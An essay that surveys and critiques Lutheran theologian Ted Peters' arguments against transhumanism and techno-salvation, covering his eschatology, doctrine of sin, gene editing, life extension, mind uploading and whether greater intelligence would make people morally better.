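# Ted Peters' theological critique of transhumanism and AI utopianism

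## Ted Peters and the theology behind his critique

Ted Peters (born 1941) is an American Lutheran theologian who has written about transhumanism since at least 2009. Transhumanism, or H+, is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence through technology. Peters thinks transhumanists expect from technology something that only God can give. But he likes a good deal of the technology, and spent much of his earlier career defending biotechnology against people who wanted to stop it.

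According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), Peters served as pastor of Trinity Lutheran Church in Chicago from 1970 to 1972 and finished a doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1973. In 1978 he moved to Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, where he taught systematic theology, the attempt to fit Christian doctrines into one coherent account. He edits the journal *Theology and Science* with Robert John Russell. His first book, from 1977, is about UFOs and religion, and later ones deal with the Trinity, sin, stem cells and the search for life in space. He calls his work public theology, by which he means theology that starts in the church, passes through academic criticism and then addresses the whole society for the common good.

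Peters (2019) explains most of the debate's recurring terms in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is simulated intelligence in a machine. Intelligence amplification (IA) uses technology to raise human intelligence; his example is a brain implant that gives immediate access to an encyclopedia. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the present human level, in either a machine or an enhanced human. The Singularity is the predicted threshold after which superintelligence improves itself and directs further evolution. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it around 2045. A "posthuman" is the biological or digital being that transhumanists expect to succeed us.

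Peters' objections to this programme rest on his doctrines about the future, sin and human creativity, all of which he worked out before he took up transhumanism.

### A future that comes from God

Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the final future of persons and the world. Peters came to it through his doctoral thesis, half of which concerned the German Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, who held that the meaning of any event depends on how the whole of history turns out. Peters soon developed the theme in his own work, with an article on "future consciousness" in 1974, another titled "Futures: Human and Divine" in 1975, a book of the same name in 1978, and a conference paper on "proleptic ethics" that June. He also belonged for a time to the World Future Society and spoke at a global conference on the future in Toronto in 1980, so he was arguing with secular futurists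 decades before he argued with transhumanists.

The developed version appears in *God: The World's Future*, a systematic theology he first published in 1992 and has revised twice. Its central term is prolepsis, the anticipation of a future reality in a concrete present case. For Peters, the decisive case is the resurrection of Jesus. Peters holds that God has promised the whole creation what Jesus has already received.

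Peters (2001) concludes from this in *Eschatology* that "to be is to have a future," and that the first thing God did for the universe was to give it one. He thinks God draws things forward by opening possibilities they did not have before, whereas we usually picture the past pushing the present along. In the same article he disagrees with Paul Tillich, an older theologian who otherwise influenced him a great deal. Tillich placed eternal life in the depth of the present moment and thought the hope for life after death a delusion. Peters replies that "resurrection of the dead" can hardly mean anything except life after death, and he follows Pannenberg in denying that finite creatures must be mortal. This puts him closer to the transhumanists than one might expect, since he agrees with them that death need not be final, though he disagrees about who can overcome it.

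In *H+ 2* (2022), on the religion site Patheos, Peters applies the doctrine to transhumanists using two Latin terms that the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann had used before him. *Futurum* is the future that people make out of resources from the past, usually called progress. *Adventus* is the future that only God can create, including the new creation in which the dead rise. Peters considers the two compatible. He says that God's *adventus* frees us at every moment from the grip of past causes, which is why human beings can make anything new at all. Technology belongs to *futurum*, and he is happy to thank transhumanists for whatever it adds to human flourishing, but he objects that they treat this next-to-last future as the final one.

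In a chapter of *God: The World's Future* that circulates separately as *An Exploration of Proleptic Ethics*, Peters asks whether a hope like this encourages people to sit and wait. He answers that the promise makes the present harder to put up with. If there will be no war in God's future, why have war now? Proleptic ethics starts from the promised end and works back to present duties, which can be quite specific. For example, Peters notes that plutonium-239 stays dangerous for some 250,000 years, and he proposes that the nuclear industry pay part of its present profits into an endowment so that later generations can afford to look after the waste dumps. He adds that such action responds to God's promise but does not fulfil it, and he warns against treating anyone's plan for the perfect society as final.

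Lauri Jäntti, who wrote a book on Peters' theology, points out an obvious difficulty with this doctrine. Cosmologists predict a universe that runs down, so Peters can get from there to a glorious future only by appealing to divine intervention. *The Futurist Theology of Ted Peters*, John B. King's review for Reading Religion, defends Peters against several of Jäntti's other criticisms but accepts this one. In the 2001 article, Peters himself calls the Christian promise "audacious" and admits that a reasonable person may find it unrealistic. He often calls transhumanist hopes unrealistic too, but he cannot mean that physics favours his own, so the charge has to rest mainly on what he thinks human beings are like.

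### Sin and the warning against utopias

For Peters, sin is a lasting estrangement from God and neighbour that is rooted in the will, and particular misdeeds are its symptoms. People can have all the knowledge they need and still decide to do harm, so, as he writes in the 2019 article, the human problem is "in the will, not the mind". He had already written a book on the subject, *Sin: Radical Evil in Soul and Society* (1994). In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, Peters (2024) applies this view to technology. He argues that each advance brings a new capacity for cruelty along with its benefits, because technology is a tool and cannot change the will of the people who use it, who remain as sinful as before.

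His main authority here is Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who, by Peters' account, lost faith in technological progress during the Depression, between the two world wars. Niebuhr argued against utopians that history reaches its completion beyond the conditions of time, so no generation will build the perfect society. He also argued, against other-worldly Christians, that this completion fulfils history rather than cancelling it, so what people do in the meantime matters. Peters accepts both points. He wants Christian preachers to present a utopian future as a goal and a spur to moral change, and to be honest about how much of it sinful people can bring about without grace. On this view, medicine can improve and poverty can shrink, but people will still be capable of undoing these gains.

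This doctrine contains two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that people misuse power however clever they are. A secular historian could accept that, and the wars that shaped Niebuhr are decent evidence for it. The second is that only divine grace can heal the will, which people accept or reject along with Christian faith. A reader who accepts only the first claim has a reason to distrust utopias, but no reason yet to prefer the Christian remedy.

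### The created co-creator

An idea from Philip Hefner, another Lutheran theologian, keeps Peters from joining those who want to halt new technology, as his doctrine of sin alone might have led him to do. Hefner described the human being as God's "created co-creator". Peters (2005) explains the phrase in *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*. Human beings are creatures, dependent on a cosmic and biological history they did not choose. They are also creators, who change history through culture and nature through science. Their purpose, according to Hefner, is to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature that gave them birth. Hefner wanted the phrase to make sense to unbelievers too, who can take "created" to mean "produced by evolution".

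Peters takes from Hefner the link between human nature and technology. If people bear the image of a God who makes new things, then inventing tools, including tools that alter ourselves, is part of what God made them for, a "divine mandate" in Peters' words. He illustrates this with the Good Samaritan. There were no hospitals for the injured man, so the Samaritan improvised one by paying an innkeeper to nurse him, while the travellers at fault passed by and did nothing. Peters directs this argument at Leon Kass, the bioethicist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. Kass wanted people to find depth in their finitude, including suffering and death, and to hold back some technologies for the sake of that depth. Peters shares Kass's distaste for shallow technological culture, but thinks Kass's position comes close to an ethic of leaving the sick as they are.

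Peters' reservation about Hefner's model is that it relies heavily on evolution, and nothing in evolution leads to a resurrection. He agrees with Russell, his co-editor, that Easter and the new creation require an act of God, because neither natural development nor human inventiveness could produce them. Small improvements in human well-being can be real anticipations of that future, but people who confuse their own products with God's new creation are heading for tragedy. Russell's correction gives Peters a standard from outside technology by which to judge it. He thinks this is necessary because, as Tillich argued, technical reasoning can supply means but cannot choose ends. Hefner had left the phrase open to both secular and religious readings, but once the resurrection sets the standard, an unbeliever can no longer use all of it.

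### "Playing God" with DNA

Peters applied these doctrines to genetics well before he applied them to computers. From 1991 to 1995 he led a project on the theological questions raised by the Human Genome Project, with $450,000 from the US National Institutes of Health. He later sat on the ethics board of Geron, a biotechnology company, and on a standards group at California's stem-cell agency. In 2008 he co-wrote a book subtitled *Why Christians Should Support Stem Cell Research*.

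The main result of the genome project was *Playing God?*, which Peters first published in 1996 and updated in 2002. In it he criticizes what he calls the gene myth, a popular belief with two halves that nearly contradict each other. The first is "puppet determinism", in which genes control everything we do and freedom is an illusion, and the second is "Promethean determinism", in which scientists who master the genes can take charge of evolution. He sums up both halves in a line that the Theopolis Institute quotes in *Genetic determinism* (2011): "The genes determine the future; we want to determine the genes." The myth comes with a commandment, "Thou shalt not play God". Peters finds that the phrase has very little theological content and works like the word "stop", without giving a reason to stop.

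Peters looks for the missing reason in "Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?", his contribution to Noreen Herzfeld's collection *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017). CRISPR is a technique for cutting and rewriting DNA at chosen points. Peters observes that people speak of "playing God" when scientists uncover nature's secrets, when doctors hold power over life and death, and when geneticists alter life and so influence the evolution of the species. The objection to geneticists depends on the assumption that inherited DNA is sacred. Some critics hold this view openly. In *Are We Asking Our Scientists to Play God?*, on the site Counterbalance, Peters quotes the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who called for "the resacralization of nature".

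Peters thinks Christians should not agree with Rifkin. In the Bible, God creates things that are distinct from God, so nothing in nature is divine, including the genome. Nature is also still changing, so there is no finished original to protect. DNA is not the essence of a person either, and Peters compares genetic therapy on a patient's body cells to removing an infected appendix. The genome project supported his view of DNA. Biologists had expected about 100,000 human genes because they assumed that more genes meant more complexity, but in 2001 they estimated some 30,000, compared with 50,000 for rice. Peters remarks that a grain of rice should be more complex than Albert Einstein under that assumption.

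Peters is still cautious about germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or early embryos so that later generations inherit the result. It might remove Huntington's disease from a family for good, but genes work together in ways that biologists only partly understand, and an edit in one place could do damage elsewhere. Peters' advice in the 2017 article is "Yes, but not yet", and he thinks the people who propose a change should have to show that it is safe. He regards this caution as temporary and the duty to heal as permanent. He also separates concern about safety, which better evidence can answer, from the similar-sounding objection that nature punishes those who trespass on it, which no evidence could answer. He kept this position after gene-edited twins were born in China in 2018. In *When Do We Edit the Human Genome?*, Peters (2019) wrote that the question was now "when" and no longer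 "if".

Peters equates the belief in nature's revenge with the Frankenstein story, or at least with the moral people usually draw from it. In the Greek myth, Zeus punishes the Titan Prometheus for stealing fire from the gods. Mary Shelley subtitled her novel *The Modern Prometheus*, and Peters argues in Herzfeld's collection that nature replaces Zeus as the punisher in the modern version. On this reading, the rule against playing God comes from pagan mythology, though people often mistake it for a Christian one. He concludes that believers in the God of the Bible need not fear nature as the Greeks feared Zeus. He returned to the theme a year later in *Playing God with Frankenstein* (2018), a short article for his own journal.

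Yet Peters returns to the same figures when he writes about transhumanism. In the Patheos post, he asks whether "the hubris of Prometheus and the recklessness of Frankenstein" are putting the human future at risk, which sounds much like the people he had been correcting. I would not call this a plain contradiction, because he had rejected only the idea of a sacred nature that hits back. He never rejected the warning about pride, for which he can cite the book of Proverbs as well as the Greeks. Still, he must say where ambition turns into pride, and he cannot draw that line at altering human nature as such, since he has already allowed it.

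He has tried to work this out alongside transhumanists. In 2014 he joined the board of the Brighter Brains Institute, a charity for poor children that the transhumanist Hank Pellissier directs. In his self-portrait *Ted Peters*, Peters (2020) calls himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" with a critical eye. He applauds the effort to build a better future but worries that human sin may turn the technology to destruction long before that future arrives.

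## His case against salvation by technology

Peters uses the term "techno-salvation" for the hope that technology will deliver what religions call salvation, including everlasting life. He argues against it most fully in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*. His argument is roughly that transhumanism is already a religion, that its confidence about the future comes from reading progress into evolution, and that its two proposed ways past death, even if they worked, would not give people what Christians mean by resurrection. He concludes that the movement "promises more than it can deliver".

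### Transhumanism as a religion

Some Buddhists and Mormons have tried to combine transhumanism with their own faiths. Peters compares this to salting seawater, because he thinks transhumanism was already religious. It has a purpose in evolution, a doctrine of technological progress, a saving power (enhanced intelligence) and a final utopia of immortal posthumans.

None of this requires a god, so Peters uses Paul Tillich's definition of religion as ultimate concern, meaning whatever people take with unconditional seriousness. Tillich thought such a concern lay beneath every culture, including secular ones, and wrote that "religion is the substance of culture". By this definition, a movement with no churches or prayers is religious if it makes claims about what matters most.

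Peters put the case to transhumanists themselves in a talk, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*. His main example was Simon Young, the author of a "transhumanist manifesto", who offers a complete philosophical system. Young argues that the world is a process of growing complexity, that human beings have an innate "will to evolve", and that they therefore ought to foster it. Peters jokingly asked his listeners whether they had thought about their will to evolve on the way to their first coffee that morning. He objected that Young derives a duty from a description of nature, a step that no scientific finding about evolution could justify.

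Young's book does look like a creed, but Tillich's definition is so wide that nationalism and Marxism would meet it too, so meeting it tells us little about transhumanism in particular. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász reach the same conclusion using a different definition. They follow the psychologist William James in defining religion through experiences that shape a person's identity, such as feelings of transcendence.

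Most transhumanists would reject the label of religion. In a survey by the sociologist James Hughes, which Villegas (2023) cites in *The desire to upload*, 62% called themselves atheist or agnostic and 24% religious or spiritual. This is consistent with Peters' view that people can hold a religion without recognizing it. A harder case for Peters is the philosopher Max More, who expects improvement to go on forever. His version of transhumanism has no final goal, so it lacks the utopia on Peters' list. Villegas disagrees with More and argues that digital immortality is effectively an end point.

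The comparison with religion works best for the Singularity. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compares Ray Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical who predicted in 1970 that Christ would soon take believers up into the air. Both men describe the future in distinct stages and expect the great change within a generation. Lindsey also promised new bodies that would not age. He set the deadline at "40 years or so" after the founding of Israel in 1948, and it passed in the late 1980s. Cole-Turner also finds profound differences between the two men. The resemblance cannot show that Kurzweil is wrong, since he argues from trends in computing and Lindsey from biblical prophecy.

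Peters calls transhumanism a religion, but his objection is that it is an unhealthy one because it cannot keep its promises. The same could be said of an overambitious government programme, so his argument depends mostly on the next two steps.

### Progress read into evolution

Peters argues that transhumanists are confident because they treat technology as the continuation of biological evolution and assume that evolution has a goal. In the passages he quotes, Kurzweil writes that the universe has the purpose of moving "toward greater intelligence and knowledge". Kurzweil also calls machine intelligence at and above the human level "inevitable", and expects it to spread from the solar system to the rest of the universe. Young calls the further evolution of humanity through biotechnology "inevitable" too. If evolution has no such goal, it does not guarantee this progress.

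Peters first made the argument in "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future", a 2008 paper that the Metanexus Institute reprinted in a 2011 collection. He called transhumanist assumptions about progress "naive" because they do not account for the human tendency to turn good into evil. In the subtitle of "Progress and Provolution", a 2011 paper in Cole-Turner's collection *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, he asked whether transhumanism will "leave sin behind". He had already answered in a 2009 conference abstract, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist Vision*, that progress "will not cure us of sin".

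The most careful reply comes from Russell Blackford, an atheist philosopher who edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, he agrees with Peters about biology. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in a given environment, and nothing in the process makes later organisms better than earlier ones. Transhumanists who think otherwise deserve criticism. But Blackford denies that they need to think otherwise, and he reconstructs Peters' argument to show where it fails:

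- Transhumanists expect the future to grow out of the present (*futurum*) and do not wait for God to bring it (*adventus*).
- Anyone who relies on *futurum* must believe in a doctrine of progress.
- That doctrine is naive, so transhumanists are naive.

The second premise is the weak one. A person can believe that the future grows out of the present by natural causes and still fear that it will be dreadful. For Blackford, the essential idea of transhumanism is only that enhancing human capacities by technology is desirable, within limits, which leaves open whether things will go well. He adds that people will sometimes use new technologies out of malice, which he considers one of several "trite truths" that transhumanists seldom state because everybody knows them.

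Some transhumanists hold a combination of views that Peters' argument excludes. In *Rational Capitulationism*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, Verdoux tentatively rejects the idea that technology improves human existence but still endorses a duty to develop posthumans. Hughes (2010), however, in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, describes his fellow transhumanists as "torn" between faith in inevitable progress and the knowledge that humanity may have no future. Peters therefore describes a real strand of the movement, which includes Kurzweil and Young, but he mistakenly treats it as the whole movement.

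Blackford also thinks Peters is too gloomy about people. Peters cited computer viruses as evidence of a destructive streak in the human mind, since their makers write them only to destroy. Blackford replies that most computer users write no viruses and regard those who do as pests. This is a fair reply if Peters meant that people are typically malicious, but it has less force against the claim that a few malicious people can do great damage with a powerful tool. Peters needs only the second claim to recommend caution.

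Peters' 2019 article contains evidence that transhumanists are not uniformly optimistic about technology. It quotes a definition by Nick Bostrom, then the best-known philosopher in the movement, who says that transhumanism studies technologies that may help people overcome their limitations, but also those that "pose a threat to the survival of the human civilization". Peters goes on to discuss only the first half of this definition. Bostrom had also written a 2002 paper on human extinction that Blackford calls the classic transhumanist treatment of the subject. Bostrom therefore did not overlook the danger, though Peters could still say that he looks for it in the wrong place, in accidents and bad policy, when the trouble lies in the will.

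### Utopia, extinction and "Frankenfear"

Peters gave extinction more attention as the editor of *AI and IA: Utopia or Extinction?* (2018), volume 5 of the Australian ethics journal *Agathon*. ATF Press sold it as a paperback from September 2019. In it, Alan Weissenbacher discusses salvation, extinction and original sin, and Levi Checketts applies Catholic social teaching to the automation of work. Neville Rochow writes about the future of rights in a possible AI dystopia, and Mark Graves about the promises and dangers of an AI that reads theology.

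Peters' own chapter is titled "Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and Frankenfear". According to the same publisher's 2024 listing for *IA and AI*, people should celebrate advances that benefit humanity, but meet "extravagant utopian promises" with "a healthy dose of Frankenfear, that is, caution". The word is an odd choice for Peters, given what he had written about the Frankenstein story, but the caution matches his advice on germline editing. Bostrom would also accept this advice.

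A greatly enlarged second edition followed, titled *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA*. It has 27 chapters, according to AI and Faith's review. ATF Press published the e-book in 2023 and the paperback in January 2025. Cheng (2026) gives the year as 2023 in a journal review, while Peters most recently cites it as 2025. In its description of the book, the publisher mentions large language models and asks whether this generation could be "morally obligated" to create a future in which human beings have no part.

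In the 2019 article, Peters wrote that no computer could handle words whose meaning depends on context. Language models now do this routinely, so his position needed some updating. Their ability weakens any doubt about whether very intelligent machines will arrive, but it doesn't affect his main argument, which is about what such machines could do for us if they did.

### Two ways past death

Peters is surprisingly open to the first of the two routes, radical life extension. Its best-known advocate, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, regards ageing as damage that medicine could repair. He expects repairs to improve quickly enough that each one keeps people alive until the next, which he calls "longevity escape velocity". People would then die only from what kills the young today, such as accidents and homicide, and an average person could expect to live at least 1,000 years. If one person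 in a thousand died each year regardless of age, the average lifespan would be 1,000 years.

Peters doesn't call this impossible. He cites the biologist Thomas Kirkwood, who wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that ageing comes from accumulated damage to molecules and cells and that researchers can intervene in its causes. Peters even asks whether the transhumanists might be realistic about this. In his talk he was more doubtful, drawing on his work for Geron. Its founder, Michael West, had hoped to beat death with stem cells, but most of the company's scientists concluded that nobody would live much beyond 120 and aimed to keep people healthy until then.

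Peters' theological objection would apply even if de Grey succeeded. In the 2022 Patheos post, he borrows it from the philosopher Benedikt Göcke, who gives three reasons why a very long life is not eternal life. Accidents or violence can still destroy an enhanced body. The universe will run down until life becomes impossible. And what matters to God is how well people live, regardless of how long. Göcke therefore calls the length of a life "eschatologically irrelevant", and Peters adds: "Not immoral. Irrelevant." The Islamic scholar Aisha Musa uses similar reasoning to allow for the technology. The Qur'an teaches that every soul will taste death, and she reasons that this includes people who live for a thousand years.

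De Grey could accept Göcke's first two reasons without changing his position, since he does not promise an end to death. The second reason could also be used against Peters, since Jäntti raises the same difficulty about Peters' own hope. If a longer life has no bearing on salvation, it doesn't compete with salvation, and it is hard to see why Peters opens the 2019 article by saying that Jesus Christ "has a new rival". His best answer would be that the rivalry concerns trust. On this view, people can safely accept more years from medicine, but they go wrong when they look to it for what only God can give.

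The second route is uploading, which Peters also calls cybernetic immortality. Kurzweil proposes to scan all the important details of a brain and reproduce them in a powerful computer. He assumes that a mind is a pattern of information that does not depend on living tissue. The person would survive as long as somebody kept the machine running and made backups. Villegas distinguishes a weak form, in which a chatbot only gives programmed responses, from a strong form, in which the uploaded person is conscious and keeps developing, and only the strong form would rival resurrection.

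Peters regards uploading as a digital version of the old dualism in which the soul leaves the body behind. He finds it funny that theologians "are hanging on to their bodies" just when transhumanists want to be rid of theirs. The comparison with dualism is only partly right, because Descartes' soul could exist without any matter, whereas a software pattern always needs something to run on. Peters himself reports Kurzweil's view that machines would serve as new bodies. Peters also needs to explain what makes the person whom God raises the same person who died. He can appeal to God's power to preserve someone's identity, but that appeal will not persuade Kurzweil, and it doesn't show that a copied pattern would fail to preserve that identity.

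In the 2024 article, Peters raises a stronger objection, which applies to both routes. He writes that transhumanists offer "an unredeemed immortality" that would make our estrangement from God and each other permanent. In his view, resurrection changes people as well as keeping them alive. A secular reader can accept part of this, since a cruel ruler who never aged would be worse than one who did. But the objection would apply equally to any cure that adds years to a life, and Peters welcomes cures. He can therefore use it to deny that long life is salvation, but not to oppose long life itself.

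### Believers who want both

Peters, the scientist and theologian Arvin Gouw, and the Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green spent more than a decade meeting transhumanists in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2022 they published an anthology, *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, in which several contributors argue that no one has to choose between religion and transhumanism.

Lincoln Cannon, of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, writes that "humanity should learn how to be God", by which he means a God who raises others up as fellow creators. Mormons already believe in an embodied God and in humans becoming divine, so Cannon sees technology as one of the means God commands them to use. James Hughes, a sociologist and Unitarian Universalist, finds that his church and transhumanism share the aim of self-transcendence "without reliance on the supernatural". Micah Redding, who founded the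 Christian Transhumanist Association in 2014, sees technology as an expression of the image of God in humans. His association wants technology to make people "more human", not posthuman.

Cannon and Hughes each reject one of Peters' assumptions. Cannon doesn't accept that everlasting life must be either God's gift or a human achievement, and Hughes doesn't look for help from beyond nature. Peters would have to defend his doctrine of God before his contrast between technology and grace could work as an objection to either view. Villegas similarly argues in his dissertation that the real conflict between Christians and transhumanists is over how far God intervenes in history.

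Redding is harder for Peters to answer because he shares so much of Peters' theology. Ronald Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian, supports Redding's side with an argument about how God acts. He agrees with Peters that Christian hope goes beyond anything creation can produce on its own, but adds that God's transforming presence always reaches creation through created things. If so, grace might come partly through technology, and Peters cannot simply treat the two as opposed.

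Other believers reject combining religion with transhumanism. The Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson objects that transhumanists plan to make the human species obsolete. Wesley J. Smith, writing in *First Things*, says that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. In 2008 Peters assured transhumanists that theologians would not stand in their way, and Blackford replied by recalling religious opposition to anaesthesia and the contraceptive pill. In his later article, Peters quotes a Vatican document that calls using genetic modification to produce a superhuman "unthinkable", which somewhat supports Blackford's point.

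Peters takes a middle position in 2024, distinguishing "Christian Transhumanism" from "Transhumanist Christianity". In the first phrase, "transhumanism" is the noun, so the transhumanist programme sets the goal and Christianity only modifies it. Peters says that no such thing exists at present, and he doubts that it could. He prefers the second, in which Christians could examine transhumanist ideas and keep those that serve the Christian mission. He imagines it as something like a denomination whose members must thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means, and rely on grace for salvation because they remain sinful.

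The distinction helps identify which goal comes first when two conflict, but much of the disagreement with Redding is about words. Redding already treats technology as a means to Christian ends, and Peters says that the association's agenda "maps a healthy path forward". The concession also weakens the first step of his argument. If transhumanism were a complete religion, a transhumanist denomination of Christianity would be as confused as Smith thinks. Peters can allow one only if Christians can accept the technology and the hope for improvement without the rest of transhumanism. In that case, the religious features he listed are not essential to transhumanism, which is close to what Blackford had told him.

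### His position in 2025 and 2026

Peters continues his argument in a series of Substack posts. In the second, *Technological Salvation?* (2025), he cites a secular ally, the physicist Adam Becker, who attacks what he calls "the ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley billionaires. Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are mainly social problems that no invention will solve, because solving them requires persuading people and treating them fairly. Peters notes, as a compliment, that Becker reaches this conclusion without any doctrine of sin or grace. This also supports Blackford's remark that the warning against trusting in progress "can stand without any theological scaffolding".

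In this post, Peters adds the theological charge of idolatry. He cites John Calvin, who called human nature "a perpetual factory of idols", and Pope Francis, who warned against putting something of human making in God's place. The charge gives believers a further reason to be wary, but for an unbeliever it can mean only that people expect too much of their machines, which Becker has already said.

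In the fourth post, from early 2026, Peters arranges the debate as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The thesis is that powerful AI will bring utopia and transhumanism will bring everlasting life. The antithesis comes from traditional believers, who see this as idolatry and call for repentance. The synthesis comes from theologians who accept technology as God's gift and use AI, and "even H+", as tools for God's purposes. Peters describes these theologians in the language of the created co-creator, which he has used himself for twenty years, so he fairly clearly sides with them.

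Peters' main source for the thesis is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei imagined that AI might help to defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and revive liberal democracy within 5 to 10 years. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", about the risks of AI. Peters finds the risks it describes close to terrifying, though he notes that Amodei expects people to manage them. He concludes that Amodei supplied the thesis in the first essay and warnings that belong to the antithesis in the second.

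Amodei doesn't fit this scheme very well. In the passage Peters quotes from the first essay, which begins with "if", Amodei promises neither immortality nor a successor species. By Peters' own summary, Amodei's hopes also depend on people holding off bad actors, not on technology alone. In the second essay, Amodei wants people to control a dangerous technology, whereas the believers in Peters' antithesis want them to repent of worshipping it, and a person can be very frightened of AI without thinking it is an idol. Peters does better here than in 2019, because he now acknowledges that the same person can hold both the hopes and the fears. But he still treats the fears as a correction from outside, although people who share the hopes have voiced them since at least Bostrom's 2002 paper.

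## Why he thinks greater intelligence would not make us better

Peters thinks transhumanists misunderstand what is wrong with human beings, and he compares their mistake to that of the ancient Gnostics, religious groups that the early church opposed. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist*, he quotes the church historian Jaroslav Pelikan, who wrote that Gnosticism taught "the cosmic redemption of the spirit through knowledge". Gnostics believed that a divine spark had fallen from a realm of light and lay smothered in each person until a redeemer brought it secret knowledge. Peters likens the spark to human intelligence and the redeemer to the Singularity. He admits that the transhumanist account is consistent, since if ignorance were the disease, more intelligence would be the right cure. But he thinks the disease is sin, which he places in the will.

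The comparison with Gnosticism suits Kurzweil, who puts his hope in intelligence, much better than it suits de Grey, who wants to repair the body, because Gnostics usually wanted to escape the body. Gnostic knowledge was also a particular truth about the soul's origin, not a general ability to solve problems. Horváth and Lovász call transhumanism "technognostic" too, but they mean that it blends confidence in technology with a religious hope for transcendence, and a person could have both without blaming evil on ignorance. Peters' argument needs only one resemblance, the belief that people would be better if they knew more, which he called the "gnostic fallacy" in 2024.

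Peters's doctrine of sin holds that people can do wrong knowingly, so ignorance cannot be the only cause of wrongdoing. Intelligence helps people reach their goals, whatever those are, so greater intelligence would give kind people more power to help and cruel people more power to hurt. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters (2022) illustrates this with earlier inventions, which gave people ploughs and swords, firecrackers and guns, medicine and poison. He therefore calls technology morally ambiguous, and says the same of intelligence, which has no built-in moral compass.

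This argument shows that intelligence is not enough to make people good, but not that it contributes nothing, and Peters is not always careful about the difference. In a Patheos post, *Is AI a Shortcut to Virtue?* (2023), he calls intelligence a necessary but not sufficient condition for moral behaviour. In the 2022 paper he says only that superintelligence would have "no necessary effect" on moral responsibility. But in *The Ebullient Transhumanist* he writes that advanced intelligence "would only provide increased opportunity for perversion, exploitation, and violence", which goes too far. A well-meaning government that understood epidemics better would save more lives without any change in anyone's will. If intelligence increases the power to help as much as the power to harm, Peters needs a further reason to expect more harm than help, and his point about ploughs and swords doesn't provide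 one.

### Love as the highest good

Peters (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, opens with a dilemma for philosophers and theologians who watch engineers imitate human reasoning. They must either stop treating rationality as the defining feature of humanity, and describe a spiritual life that does not depend on it, or find a way to discredit the growing faith in a posthuman future. Peters chooses both. He can do so because the options don't conflict, so the dilemma is really a pair of tasks. In the 2022 paper he combines them with his three recommendations from 2019 to make five concerns for a public theologian:

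- Contest the view that rationality defines humanity, and describe spirituality without resting it on reason alone.
- Weaken faith in the posthuman future by pointing out that technology and intelligence can serve evil as well as good.
- Insist that agape, and not intelligence, shows people how to live a godly life.
- Show that the hope for posthuman superintelligence is unrealistic and likely to end in the sort of tragedy that follows a false messiah.
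- Be grateful for whatever the research adds to human wellbeing and the common good.

Agape is self-giving love of God and neighbour. Peters thinks it begins in divine grace and appears in people as compassion, and that intelligence gives people no advantage in it. He compares superintelligence to a scoop of ice cream and love to the hot fudge on top, but the image suits the highest good poorly because a topping is optional. Ranking love above intelligence will appeal to many secular readers, because if intelligence were the highest good, people with severe intellectual disabilities would have less of what matters most. Peters quotes Augustine, who counted people with unusual bodies and abilities as fully human, though Augustine still required them to be rational animals.

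To explain why love has this rank, Peters turns to the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup (1905–1981). Løgstrup held that people become who they are through others, rather than starting out as separate individuals and then adding relationships. The way we treat someone can make that person's world larger or smaller, safer or more threatening. The effect may be a passing mood, or it may decide whether the person's life flourishes. Løgstrup thinks this power contains a silent demand to use it for the other's good. Peters identifies the demand with the commandment to love one's neighbour, and says it belonged to the human condition before Moses received it on Sinai.

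An unbeliever can accept Løgstrup's demand, and greater intelligence would not release anyone from it. But Peters objected when Simon Young derived a duty from a description of evolution, and here Peters derives one from a description of human relationships. Løgstrup could reply that holding part of someone's life in your hands is already a moral situation, whereas growing complexity is not. That difference seems real, but Peters would have to argue for it.

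If love is the highest good, then health, long life and intelligence are penultimate goods, worth having but not life's final purpose. Peters accuses transhumanists of treating them as ultimate. He quotes the theologian Adam Willows, who observes that theologians share transhumanist values such as longevity, reliable memory and greater equality, but regard none of them as ultimate. Another theologian, Langdon Gilkey, warned that even the most creative human activities can become "demonic" when people make them self-sufficient and central.

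The charge is hard to prove against Nick Bostrom, one of Peters' main examples. In the passage Peters quotes, Bostrom imagines superintelligent people who are "autopotent", able to understand and control themselves so completely that they can take on any inner state they choose. Bostrom treats intelligence as a means here and leaves open the ends it would serve. Peters objects that Bostrom gives no reason to think greater intelligence would bring greater spiritual integrity. Yet people who could choose any inner state could choose to be more compassionate. This is the most serious difficulty for Peters' argument, because the technology would then be changing the will.

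### Could technology change the will?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want researchers to look for genetic or other biological means of making people morally better, which they call moral bioenhancement. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, while people now have weapons that could end life on Earth. They add that doing great harm is much easier than doing great good, because a life depends on countless conditions and a killer has to remove only one of them. Any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization needed a ten-year programme covering every country to eradicate smallpox, whereas someone who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic far more quickly.

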